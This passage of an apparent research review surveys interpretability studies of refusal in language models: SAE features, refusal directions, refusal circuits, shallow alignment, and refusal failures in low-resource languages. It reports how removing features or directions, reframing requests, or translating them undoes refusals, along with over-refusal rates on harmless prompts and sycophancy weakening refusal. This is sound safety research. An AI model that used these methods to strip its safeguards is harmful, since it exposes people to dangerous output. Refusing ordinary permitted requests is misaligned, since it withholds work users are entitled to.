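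Better evidence comes from comparing requests that a model refuses with reframed versions that it accepts. Swain and Dutta did this for three chat models, looking at ten features in each. Twenty of the 30 features became less active on the accepted version, and suppression had increased for 19 of those. Of the ten that became more active, suppression had increased for only two. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt reversed up to 29% of refusals, compared with 5% for random features. Suppression therefore seems to contribute to these models' acceptance of harmful requests.

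In Qwen3 8B, the highest-scoring features tend to point away from the refusal direction, but removing them still weakens refusal. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both began their searches with features close to that direction, so they could have missed features like these.

### Act, framing and type of content

Swain and Dutta examined ten features in Gemma 2 2B more closely. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash examples of the model's replies before and after they removed each feature, and asked it to describe what the feature does. They concluded from these descriptions that the model divides harm in three ways.

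| Dimension | Distinctions | A feature that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Act requested | Creating, distributing or disclosing | Requests to share or spread harmful material that already exists |
| Framing | Direct command, story or institutional manipulation | Short commands to do something harmful |
| Type of content | Practical crime, disinformation or confidential information | Requests to reveal classified, medical or financial information |

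Removing specialised features tended to have the largest effect on refusals. Removing the feature for confidential information reversed 85% of the refusals on which it was active, while removing the broadest feature, which covered nearly every kind of harm, reversed 49%. Swain and Dutta attribute the difference to overlap, since several features cover the same common subjects but only one covers each specialised subject.

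If this division is correct, the model separates what the user wants done from what the material is about, which is a much richer representation than a list of bad topics. But the examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the features respond to wording. Nearly all the requests associated with the distribution feature begin with "share" or "spread", and the command feature responds to short requests that begin with verbs such as "steal" or "provide". Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether the distribution feature also responds to a request to share a recipe, and whether it still responds to a harmful request that uses neither verb.

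More importantly, this version of Gemma 2 2B is a base model with no safety training, and it "refuses" mostly by deflecting or repeating the prompt. The ten features may show how a model trained on ordinary text comes to organise harmful requests, but they can't show what a model learns from being trained to refuse.

### How far to trust the labels

Language models write most feature labels. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues took theirs from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. There, a model such as GPT-4o-mini labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. This process does not test what the feature does inside the model. For example, Yeo and colleagues list a refusal feature in Llama whose label is about advertising and promotional content. They warn that such explanations may have no causal basis, and read the labels only after testing the features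 by intervention.

Prakash and colleagues found an even larger mismatch. Some of their critical features were labeled as being about harm and violence, but most were labeled as being about punctuation or programming. They suggest that the general text used to label the features may contain too few relevant passages to reveal a feature's role in refusal. Alternatively, the features may represent grammatical structure, in which case removing hundreds of them could end a refusal by disrupting the model's normal processing. The control with random features is evidence against general disruption, but it doesn't show what the critical features represent.

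They also asked three people to assign features to categories of harm, using the labels and the passages that activated each feature most. The majority's answer matched the feature's pattern of activity only 13.42% of the time. The method of comparison may partly explain this low figure, because it assigned a feature to a category if the feature was active at all on prompts of that kind. A feature for commas would then belong to every category, although a person would reasonably answer "none".

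The features also depend on how researchers train the SAE. Prakash and colleagues cite work in which two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. According to He and colleagues, a larger dictionary can split one stable feature into several narrower ones, and a narrow feature can take over part of the activity of a broader one. A study may therefore report separate features for several kinds of harm either because the model distinguishes them or because the dictionary was large.

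The text an SAE is trained on also affects what it captures. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs trained on base models. When they trained one further on chat data, the cosine similarity between Gemma's refusal direction and the SAE's reconstruction of it rose from 0.86 to 0.98, so the original SAE had missed part of that direction.

A feature's measured effect is generally more trustworthy than its label. The experimental finding that suppressing one set of features halves the activity of another would hold even if every label were wrong. Calling the first set "harm features" is an interpretation. It would be more convincing if the label correctly predicted how the features respond to new requests, including harmless ones that use the same words as harmful ones.

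### Necessary but not sufficient

Removing features shows only what refusal depends on. Swain and Dutta also ran the opposite test in Gemma 2 2B, using 182 reframed requests that the model had accepted. For each request, they restored a single safety feature to the strength it had when the model refused the original version. The model then refused only 27 of the requests (14.8%).

The features that were most necessary were not the ones that best restored refusal.

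| Feature, by its label | Refusals reversed by removing it | Refusals regained by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 85% | 10% |
| Short harmful commands | 82% | 0% |
| Practical instructions for crime | 79% | 10% |
| Social manipulation | 56% | 25% |
| Nearly all kinds of harm | 49% | 30% |

Each row is based on only a few requests. The zero for commands is unsurprising because that feature's average strength on the original prompts was zero, so restoring that value could hardly have changed anything. The feature becomes active only while the model writes its reply. Still, the overall result suggests that refusal in this model needs several features at once, so losing one can be enough to end it, and restoring one doesn't make up for the loss of the others.

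Broad interventions, such as those using a whole refusal direction or the ten-feature averages of Joad and colleagues, can make a model refuse. Strengthening a single feature can also be enough if it is at the right point in the circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer the disguised bomb request, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened a feature for making a bomb to ten times its usual activity. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Strengthening features that respond to the word "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, and never made it the most likely reply. In this case, refusal depended on the model recognising what the user wanted done.

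## What safety training changes in the network

Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model learns about separate harms from ordinary text and that later training connects them. If they are right, safety training strengthens and joins parts that already exist rather than building a new mechanism. Comparisons of models before and after safety training mostly favour strengthening, but the evidence is less clear for base models whose training text predates ChatGPT.

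### Refusal in base models

A base model's training text contains many conversations in which someone declines a request. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions, each formatted as a user's message to an assistant. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, while the chat models built from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not simply failing to cooperate.

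The researchers then computed refusal directions in the chat models and applied them to the base models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the chat model's direction from the base model ended most of its refusals, and adding the direction made it refuse far more often. Chat training apparently strengthened a refusal mechanism that already worked in the base models. Maruyama and Pace's finding that harm directions begin to affect refusal partway through the first stage of training also suggests this.

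In the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, chat training seems to have added something new. The base model refused about half of the harmful instructions, but removing a refusal direction made little difference. In Vicuna, the chat model built from it, removing a direction reduced refusals only if the direction came from Vicuna itself. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, or, when the researchers steered it, claimed not to understand, while Vicuna's gave long moral explanations.

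The difference may come from the training text. LLaMA 1's text predates ChatGPT, but Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came later and may have learned from text that includes other assistants' stock refusals, which would have given them some safety training before their developers began any. Kissane and colleagues later tested Pythia 12B, which learned from a public collection of text older than ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. Ordinary text can therefore produce some refusal, but the strong, transferable control in Gemma and Qwen may come partly from earlier chat models.

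### A search for the neurons behind refusal

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a base model refuse. They describe a small circuit in each of three models. By itself, the circuit refuses every harmful test prompt, although the whole model refuses fewer than half.

Their search covers the MLPs. In these models an MLP has three weight matrices. Two of them expand the activation into longer lists, which the model multiplies together entry by entry, and the third brings the result back to the original length. Yu and colleagues count each row of each matrix as a neuron and give it a switch, set to 1 to keep the neuron or 0 to remove it. The model's weights don't change. Training adjusts only the switches, to minimise

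loss = L(refusals; circuit) + L(harmful answers; rest) + λ Σ (average switch value in each matrix)

Here L is the usual next-token loss. The left-hand term is low when the kept neurons make the model write refusals. The middle term is low when the model writes harmful answers with only the removed neurons running, which prevents the search from keeping every neuron. The right-hand term is lower for smaller circuits. Because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the search keeps a continuous score for each switch, rounds it when the model runs, and updates the score as if it had not been rounded.

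| Model | Refusals, whole model | Refusals, circuit only | Density of the circuit | Refusals, rest of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.04% | 100% | 0.74% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.15% | 100% | 0.80% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.63% | 100% | 0.75% | 0% |

The test prompts came from BeaverTails, a different dataset from the one used in the search. On HarmBench, another benchmark, removing the circuit reduced refusals below 1% in all three models. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak refusal circuits, which safety training develops.

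According to the appendix, the Mistral results come from the Instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The evidence about base models therefore comes only from Llama and Qwen.

### Found or made by the search

Choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training. The search chose from over a million neurons in each model, and the loss rewards any selection that produces refusals, whether or not the whole model uses those neurons to refuse. Llama's rise from 48% to 100% may mean that the rest of the network normally suppresses the circuit, as Yu and colleagues' account implies, or that the search assembled a circuit that refuses more reliably than any in the original model.

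The 100% figure shows that the circuit can produce refusals, but not that it responds to harm. Yu and colleagues searched for the circuit using 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used no harmless prompts in the search, so a circuit that refused every request would have done perfectly well. They also do not report running the isolated circuit on harmless prompts; they measured over-refusal only in models they had retrained.

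The circuit is also less isolated than the term "circuit" implies, because the search removes only MLP neurons and leaves every attention head running. The heads could do much of the prompt processing, or the few remaining neurons could push the model towards one stock reply.

The removal test has a similar weakness. The middle term of the loss selects neurons whose removal leads to harmful answers, so a large effect is partly a result of how the neurons were chosen. As a control, Yu and colleagues removed one random set of neurons of the same size. This barely changed the share of harmful replies in Llama. In Qwen it raised the share from 33% to 64%, more than half the increase from removing the circuit, so Qwen's refusals seem easy to disrupt in general.

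According to the appendix, the isolated circuits were tested on 50 prompts. Even if all 50 were refused, the true refusal rate could still be about 94%. The whole-model rates in the table must come from different numbers of prompts, because a test on 50 prompts can only give multiples of 2%.

A more decisive control would repeat the search with a fixed, unrelated sentence in place of the refusals, or in a network with random weights. If the search still found equally good circuits, its success with refusals would be weak evidence of what the base model had learned. Without such a control, Kissane and colleagues' steering results are better evidence that base models contain a working refusal mechanism, because their method did not select thousands of neurons to produce refusals.

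### Overlap, drift and training inside the circuit

Repeated searches on the same model found different circuits. Yu and colleagues compared them by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two circuits have in common divided by the number in either. Independent searches had an average similarity of 0.26. For two circuits of 10,000 neurons, this means about 4,100 shared neurons:

4,100 / (10,000 + 10,000 − 4,100) ≈ 0.26

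Random circuits of this density would have a similarity below 0.01, so the circuits found by the searches overlap more than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may support basic language ability, in which case the overlap would not be specific to refusal. They interpret the differences as redundancy, with several circuits each able to produce refusals. But the search would also return a different circuit each time if it were assembling circuits that produce refusals and could do so in many ways.

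They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints. The similarity between circuits from one checkpoint to the next fell from 98% at the start of training to 78% after 20 checkpoints. These figures can't be compared directly with the 26%, because each search started from the previous checkpoint's circuit and so tended to stay near it. Some of the change may also come from the search rather than the model. Repeating the search on an unchanged checkpoint, starting from the first result, would show how much.

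Yu and colleagues propose that this drift causes the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities after safety training, because changes to the refusal circuit also affect weights that serve other purposes. They therefore trained models to refuse while updating only the circuit's neurons. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning.

| Weights that training could change | Harmful replies on HarmBench | Harmful replies to XSTest's harmful requests | Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests |
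|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| All layers | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| Circuit only | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% |

Training the circuit worked better on HarmBench than training every layer and caused much less over-refusal. But the model still gave harmful replies to 62% of XSTest's harmful requests, almost as many as before training. It had learned to refuse the plainly harmful requests in HarmBench but not to tell XSTest's harmful requests from harmless ones in similar words, so its low over-refusal rate is not a sign of better judgement.

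Refusal training works better on the circuit's neurons than on an equal number of random neurons. Across four training runs per model, harmful replies on HarmBench averaged 5% for the circuit and 20% for random neurons in Llama, 11% and 20% in Qwen, and 5% and 13% in Mistral. For Qwen and Mistral, this circuit was smaller than the one in the removal test. The benefit to other abilities seems to come from how few neurons are trained rather than which ones. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.3% to 48.9% after training the circuit, 49.1% after training random neurons and 45.8% after training all layers.

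### Changes to the first words of a reply

SafeEvo concerns which neurons change, while the token-by-token comparison by Qi and colleagues concerns where in the reply the change appears. They called the concentration in the first few tokens shallow safety alignment. For the comparison, they used harmful instructions that already had harmful answers. At each position k, the trained model and its base model received the instruction and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and the researchers compared their predictions for the next token by KL divergence:

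D(k) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The trained model gives v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), so identical predictions have a divergence of zero.

Suppose only two continuations are possible, one that refuses and one that helps. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at the opening, and the base model 0.30 and 0.70, the divergence is

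0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.70) ≈ 0.96

Partway through a harmful answer, the probabilities might be 0.62 and 0.38 for the trained model and 0.60 and 0.40 for the base model, a divergence of about 0.001. Similarly, in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training rewards. People who write example replies do not normally begin a harmful answer and then change course, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where a penalty could teach it to recover. The resulting safeguard fails easily if the opening goes wrong, and a little further training can undo it.

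Qi and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from this account. They added training examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This increased the divergence at later positions and often made the models more robust. The shallowness therefore comes from the training data rather than from a limit on what a model can learn.

Later work supports this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with staged preference training and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. The improvement extended past the opening of the reply: between token positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The 200 unsafe replies tested resembled the training data, so the effect could be smaller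 on unfamiliar ones.

Even when safety training changes behaviour only shallowly, the model can still represent harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and read the activations at those tokens. The signal of harmfulness became clearer the further the reply had gone, but the models did not use this information to stop.

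### Three ways of teaching refusal

Qi and colleagues' explanation implies that the form of training matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The second used the same prompts but put reasoning written by GPT-4o before each answer, explaining why the request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training that combines imitation of the chosen reply with a term that raises that reply's odds relative to the rejected one.

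The left number in each cell is the share of replies to StrongREJECT prompts that were harmful. Most of these prompts disguise a harmful request. The right number is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
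| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning caused the most over-refusal in every model and was the least effective at reducing harmful replies. Adding reasoning to the training data reduced both. In Gemma it nearly eliminated over-refusal, which suggests that explanations in the data can help a model learn when to refuse and not just how. Llama still refused 43% of the harmless prompts, so the benefit isn't reliable. The over-refusal counts also rely on a search for set phrases, which may miss a refusal that comes at the end of an argument.

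ORPO gave the lowest rates of harmful replies, but Nguyen and colleagues overstate how well matched the comparison is. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so they trained it on 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset instead of the mixture used for the other methods. The larger share of safety data, as well as the method, could explain its strong refusals.

Training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each method moved it differently. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions were strongest between layers 22 and 30, while the direction from training with reasoning grew gradually stronger through the network.

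Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a different pathway to refusal, but there is a simpler possible explanation. A model trained to reason first does not have to settle on a refusal before the first word of its output, so the refusal signal could be weaker at that point even if the mechanism is the same. Measuring the direction again at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, would show whether the mechanism is different or the same one is acting later.

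These results are consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. Training can rotate a direction without replacing it, and the rotated direction can still control refusal in the base model even if it only partly overlaps with the original. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Du and colleagues (2025) found that later training changes the refusal direction but largely preserves how the model represents knowledge.

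### Heads, neurons and layers

Researchers have reported that very different components produce refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that carry the effects of safety training. They took two pairs of models, one based on a Qwen model and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received extra safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other. If the recipient began to refuse, the copied weights carried at least part of what safety training had added. They call the recipients "base" models, but the Qwen recipient had already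 received further training in reasoning.

The tests of these hybrids used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the recipient answered. In the largest test, with 100 harmful prompts and the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights into the recipient made it refuse 61 prompts it had previously answered, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. In smaller tests with both pairs, copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. However, MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights, so copying them also replaces more of the network.

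Attention still matters. Zong and colleagues chose 100 prompts that the safety-trained model refused, and the hybrid with only the new MLP weights failed to refuse 39 of them. Copying only the new attention weights recovered just 8 refusals. At least some of the 39 missing refusals must therefore depend on changes to both kinds of weight, or on parts of the model that neither hybrid included.

Copying the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. Of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the recipient had answered, the same hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2. Given this selection, 33% does not estimate how often the hybrid refuses harmless prompts in general. The result does show that correct and mistaken refusals depend largely on the same part of the network, as one would expect if both come from a signal that only approximates harm.

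Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In six searches, they built hybrids by adding the most useful block at each step, and layers 8–11 came first every time. However, the block's effect or its lead over other blocks was sometimes small. With the Llama pair, it transferred only three refusals across 90 prompts. In both searches on one of the benchmarks, it tied with other blocks on refusals and came first only because its other replies were safer. In the 100-prompt test, it transferred 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23.

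Another result from the same paper casts doubt on a single mid-network location. In the Qwen pair, copying every weight in the second half of the network transferred 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8–11, transferred 24. The Llama pair showed nearly the reverse. On one benchmark, copying the first half transferred 18 refusals out of 30, and copying the second half transferred none. The two pairs had different safety training and different architectures, and either could explain the different results.

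A block's effect depends on which other blocks are present. On one benchmark, six blocks of the Qwen pair transferred 24 of 30 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced this to 19 and slightly increased over-refusal. Safety training adjusts all the layers together, so a layer may depend on changes in other layers that a hybrid lacks.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect on refusal peaked much later in the network, in the late layers of all three models. They used activation patching, which copies activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. The most important components varied by model and training method. In Llama, a head in layer 30 worked against refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, while an MLP in layer 31 strongly promoted it after training with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. In Gemma, the effects after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were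 spread so evenly across components that their ranking changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

Such results can all be correct. Suppose safety training changes only the MLP in layer 10, which now writes a stronger harm signal. An attention head in layer 20 then carries the signal to the last token before the reply, and an MLP in layer 30 turns it into "I cannot". Both of these later components are the same as in the base model.

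Copying weights between the trained model and the base model would show that safety training changed layer 10, the only layer whose weights differ. Two other tests would point to layers that training did not change. Removing heads one at a time would identify layer 20. Copying the whole activation at the last token would have no effect before layer 20 and a large effect after it, because the signal reaches that token only at layer 20. Late layers will often look important in this last test, since an activation contains everything earlier layers have written to it.

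The actual studies differ in just these ways.

| Method | What it can identify | Location reported |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switches (Yu and colleagues) | MLP neurons that can produce refusals; heads are outside the search | Under 1% of MLP neurons, with a different selection in each search |
| Copied weights (Zong and colleagues) | Weights that differ between two models and carry refusal | MLPs, with some concentration in layers 8–11 |
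| Copied activations (Nguyen and colleagues) | Places where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts affects the reply | Late layers, with heads or MLPs depending on model and training |
| Strength of the refusal direction (Nguyen and colleagues) | Layers where the two sets of prompts differ most | Layers 22–30 in Llama and Qwen, except after training with reasoning |

Even the last two methods, applied to the same models, identified different layers, and the choice of layer affected steering. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at the layers where it was strongest cut harmful replies by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects cut them by 5.8 points, so a layer that is important in passing on a decision may not be a good place to change it.

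Training neurons chosen by a different rule can also teach the model a different behaviour. To compare with their own circuit, Yu and colleagues trained only "safety neurons", selected for their strong activity on harmful prompts. Llama then gave no harmful replies on HarmBench, but it refused 86.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. These neurons may respond to wording that harmful and harmless prompts share, in which case training them to produce refusals would make the model refuse both.

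### Training one trait and testing another

Safety training could also work by changing a more general disposition, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. A sycophantic model might comply with harmful requests because it is too eager to agree, in which case reducing its sycophancy should strengthen refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models.

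Each model was prompted to write a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same requests, such as one to assess a bad plan. The sparse-autoencoder feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer was then chosen for steering. Steering with this feature changed whether the models answered sycophantically. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, strengthening it turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic.

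Next, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, adding the feature's direction to the activations throughout training. When they removed the direction afterwards, the models were less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The added direction had already pushed the models towards flattering replies, so the weights had to change less to reproduce them. Subtracting the direction during training left the models more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did.

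Refusal did not reliably improve when sycophancy fell. In the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the refusal rate on 296 harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points, or about five requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Raising sycophancy did not consistently weaken refusal either, and adding random features sometimes improved refusal as much as adding the chosen feature did.

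This is fairly strong evidence against a single disposition behind both traits, at least in these models. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request used to choose the feature, with compliance as the sycophantic answer. The feature could therefore have captured something relevant to refusal, but changing sycophancy through it had no consistent effect on refusal.

The two traits were more closely connected when the user pressed for an answer. Wang and colleagues repeated the 296 requests, adding an appeal to trust, praise or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic replies reduced refusal of these versions by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Selected models trained with the added feature regained 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points. The recovery is less certain than the loss because these models were selected and some of the successful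 training settings were exploratory.

The appeals also told the model to comply, so the drop in refusals could reflect greater obedience to instructions, a stronger tendency to please, or both. Either way, training on replies that merely flatter the user weakened refusal, and a test using harmful requests without such appeals could miss this.

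## How refusal changes with language, answer format, reasoning and tools

Like emotional appeals from the user, a change of language or access to tools can weaken refusal. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Yoruba, or refuse in conversation but carry out the task once it has software tools. It may have failed to recognise the harm, in which case it has to learn to recognise it in the new condition. Or it may have recognised the harm and complied anyway, in which case it needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

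Researchers can test this by giving a model the same requests under both conditions and using its activations to measure whether it recognizes harm. If this measure falls along with the refusal rate, the model recognizes harm less well. If it stays high while refusals disappear, the model still recognizes harm, but this no longer leads it to refuse. The test works only if the measure tracks harm rather than refusal or wording, and not all available studies meet that condition.

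### One refusal direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts from the 2024 refusal experiment into 13 languages. They tested three chat models on 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard to classify them. The table shows how often the models complied in four of the languages.

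| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Despite these differences, refusal directions computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts were roughly parallel, and each controlled refusal across the whole set of languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

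A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse less often in one, because harmful requests in that language may shift its activations less along the direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever the reading along the direction exceeds 3. In English, harmless requests average 1 and harmful ones 5. In the other language, the averages are 1 and 2.5, so the model refuses the average harmful request only in English. The difference of means still points the same way in both languages, with a cosine similarity of 1, and adding 2 to every reading would make the model refuse the average harmful request in either language.

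Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Their silhouette scores only partly support this. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, so it separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied far more often in Yoruba. The harmful prompts that the models accepted provide better evidence. Their activations lay between those of refused harmful prompts and those of harmless prompts, and shifting these activations towards those of the refused prompts made the models refuse nearly all the prompts they had accepted.

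The claim of universality also depends on the choice of prompts. For each language, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model showed little tendency to refuse, then computed the direction from the rest. The parallel directions are therefore evidence about requests that already triggered some refusal in that language, and weaker evidence about requests that did not.

### Languages with less training data

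Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data by most standards. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B in three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but reduced it only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

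Ivanova also removed directions computed from each language. A high compliance rate leaves little room for an increase, so she measured the share of the remaining room that each removal used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Directions from English and Belarusian generally had large effects. She concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language tested, which is too strong. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so

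Δ = (0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) ≈ 0.63

The Tajik direction evidently contains part of the shared control. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova intervened, but the two were more similar several layers later. A researcher who examines only one layer could therefore conclude that a signal is missing when it is in another layer.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) is a benchmark that allows a more direct test of recognition. It pairs 385 harmful English requests with harmless counterparts, each made by replacing the harmful phrase. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra translated both versions and grouped the 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by the amount of training data available. With ordinary translation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of harmful requests in the tier with the most data and over 70% in the two tiers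 with the least. In the lowest tier, average compliance was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 35% for Aya Expanse 8B.

Some of this compliance may not have been harmful. Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply as compliance unless WildGuard classified it as a refusal. They screened out replies in the wrong language but not irrelevant ones, so a confused answer to a poor translation would count as compliance. Ivanova's results have a similar weakness, since she checked machine translations through related languages rather than as a native speaker.

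Probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where the models often complied. This is only modest evidence that the models recognized harm, because a probe could learn the words that differ between the two versions. The results for Yoruba and Zulu, in the bottom tier, are more informative because AUROC approached 0.5 in the late layers, which means the probes could barely detect even the difference in wording just before the reply.

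Ifebi and colleagues also measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along one refusal direction, optimised to work across languages. The gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. Proportionally, the gap shrank most outside English for Llama, which also complied most often in the bottom tier. It shrank least for Aya, which had the lowest compliance there. This matches the numerical example, where the direction stays the same but there is less movement along it.

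They classified most failures as "mixed", meaning that the harm signal and the refusal signal were both weak. None of the failures occurred when the harm signal was adequate. This suggests that recognition of harm weakens first, and that the refusal mechanism still works but receives too little input.

### A shared harm signal in Sarvam-30B

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. The paper argues that a failure to detect harm does not explain why the model complies more often in Indian languages. Its evidence comes from 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

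At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. A probe's accuracy in identifying a prompt's language was also lowest at this layer, at 40%, compared with over 95% near the beginning and end of the network. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and was largest in the final layers.

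Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely associated with harm in each language and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. The similarity between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at the last layer, no more than chance. They suggest that the harm signal is shared across languages, but that the model uses different components in different languages to turn it into refusal. Overlap fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and 28% on average in the Indian languages.

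However, Kompella and Mahajan's own measurements suggest that recognition is also weaker in the Indian languages. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the others, so harmful and harmless requests lay closer together outside English. A harm probe was about 7 percentage points less accurate in the Indian languages. Refused requests had higher harm readings than accepted ones, by up to 0.95 standard deviations. This difference is substantial by ordinary statistical standards, though Kompella and Mahajan call it weak.

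The steering results also suggest that the harm signal is weak, rather than that its link to refusal is broken. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at each step as the model wrote its reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted in the Indian languages, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm signal could therefore still lead to refusal once it was stronger. This is consistent with the harm and refusal directions being perpendicular, because later layers can compute a refusal signal from a harm signal that points in a different direction.

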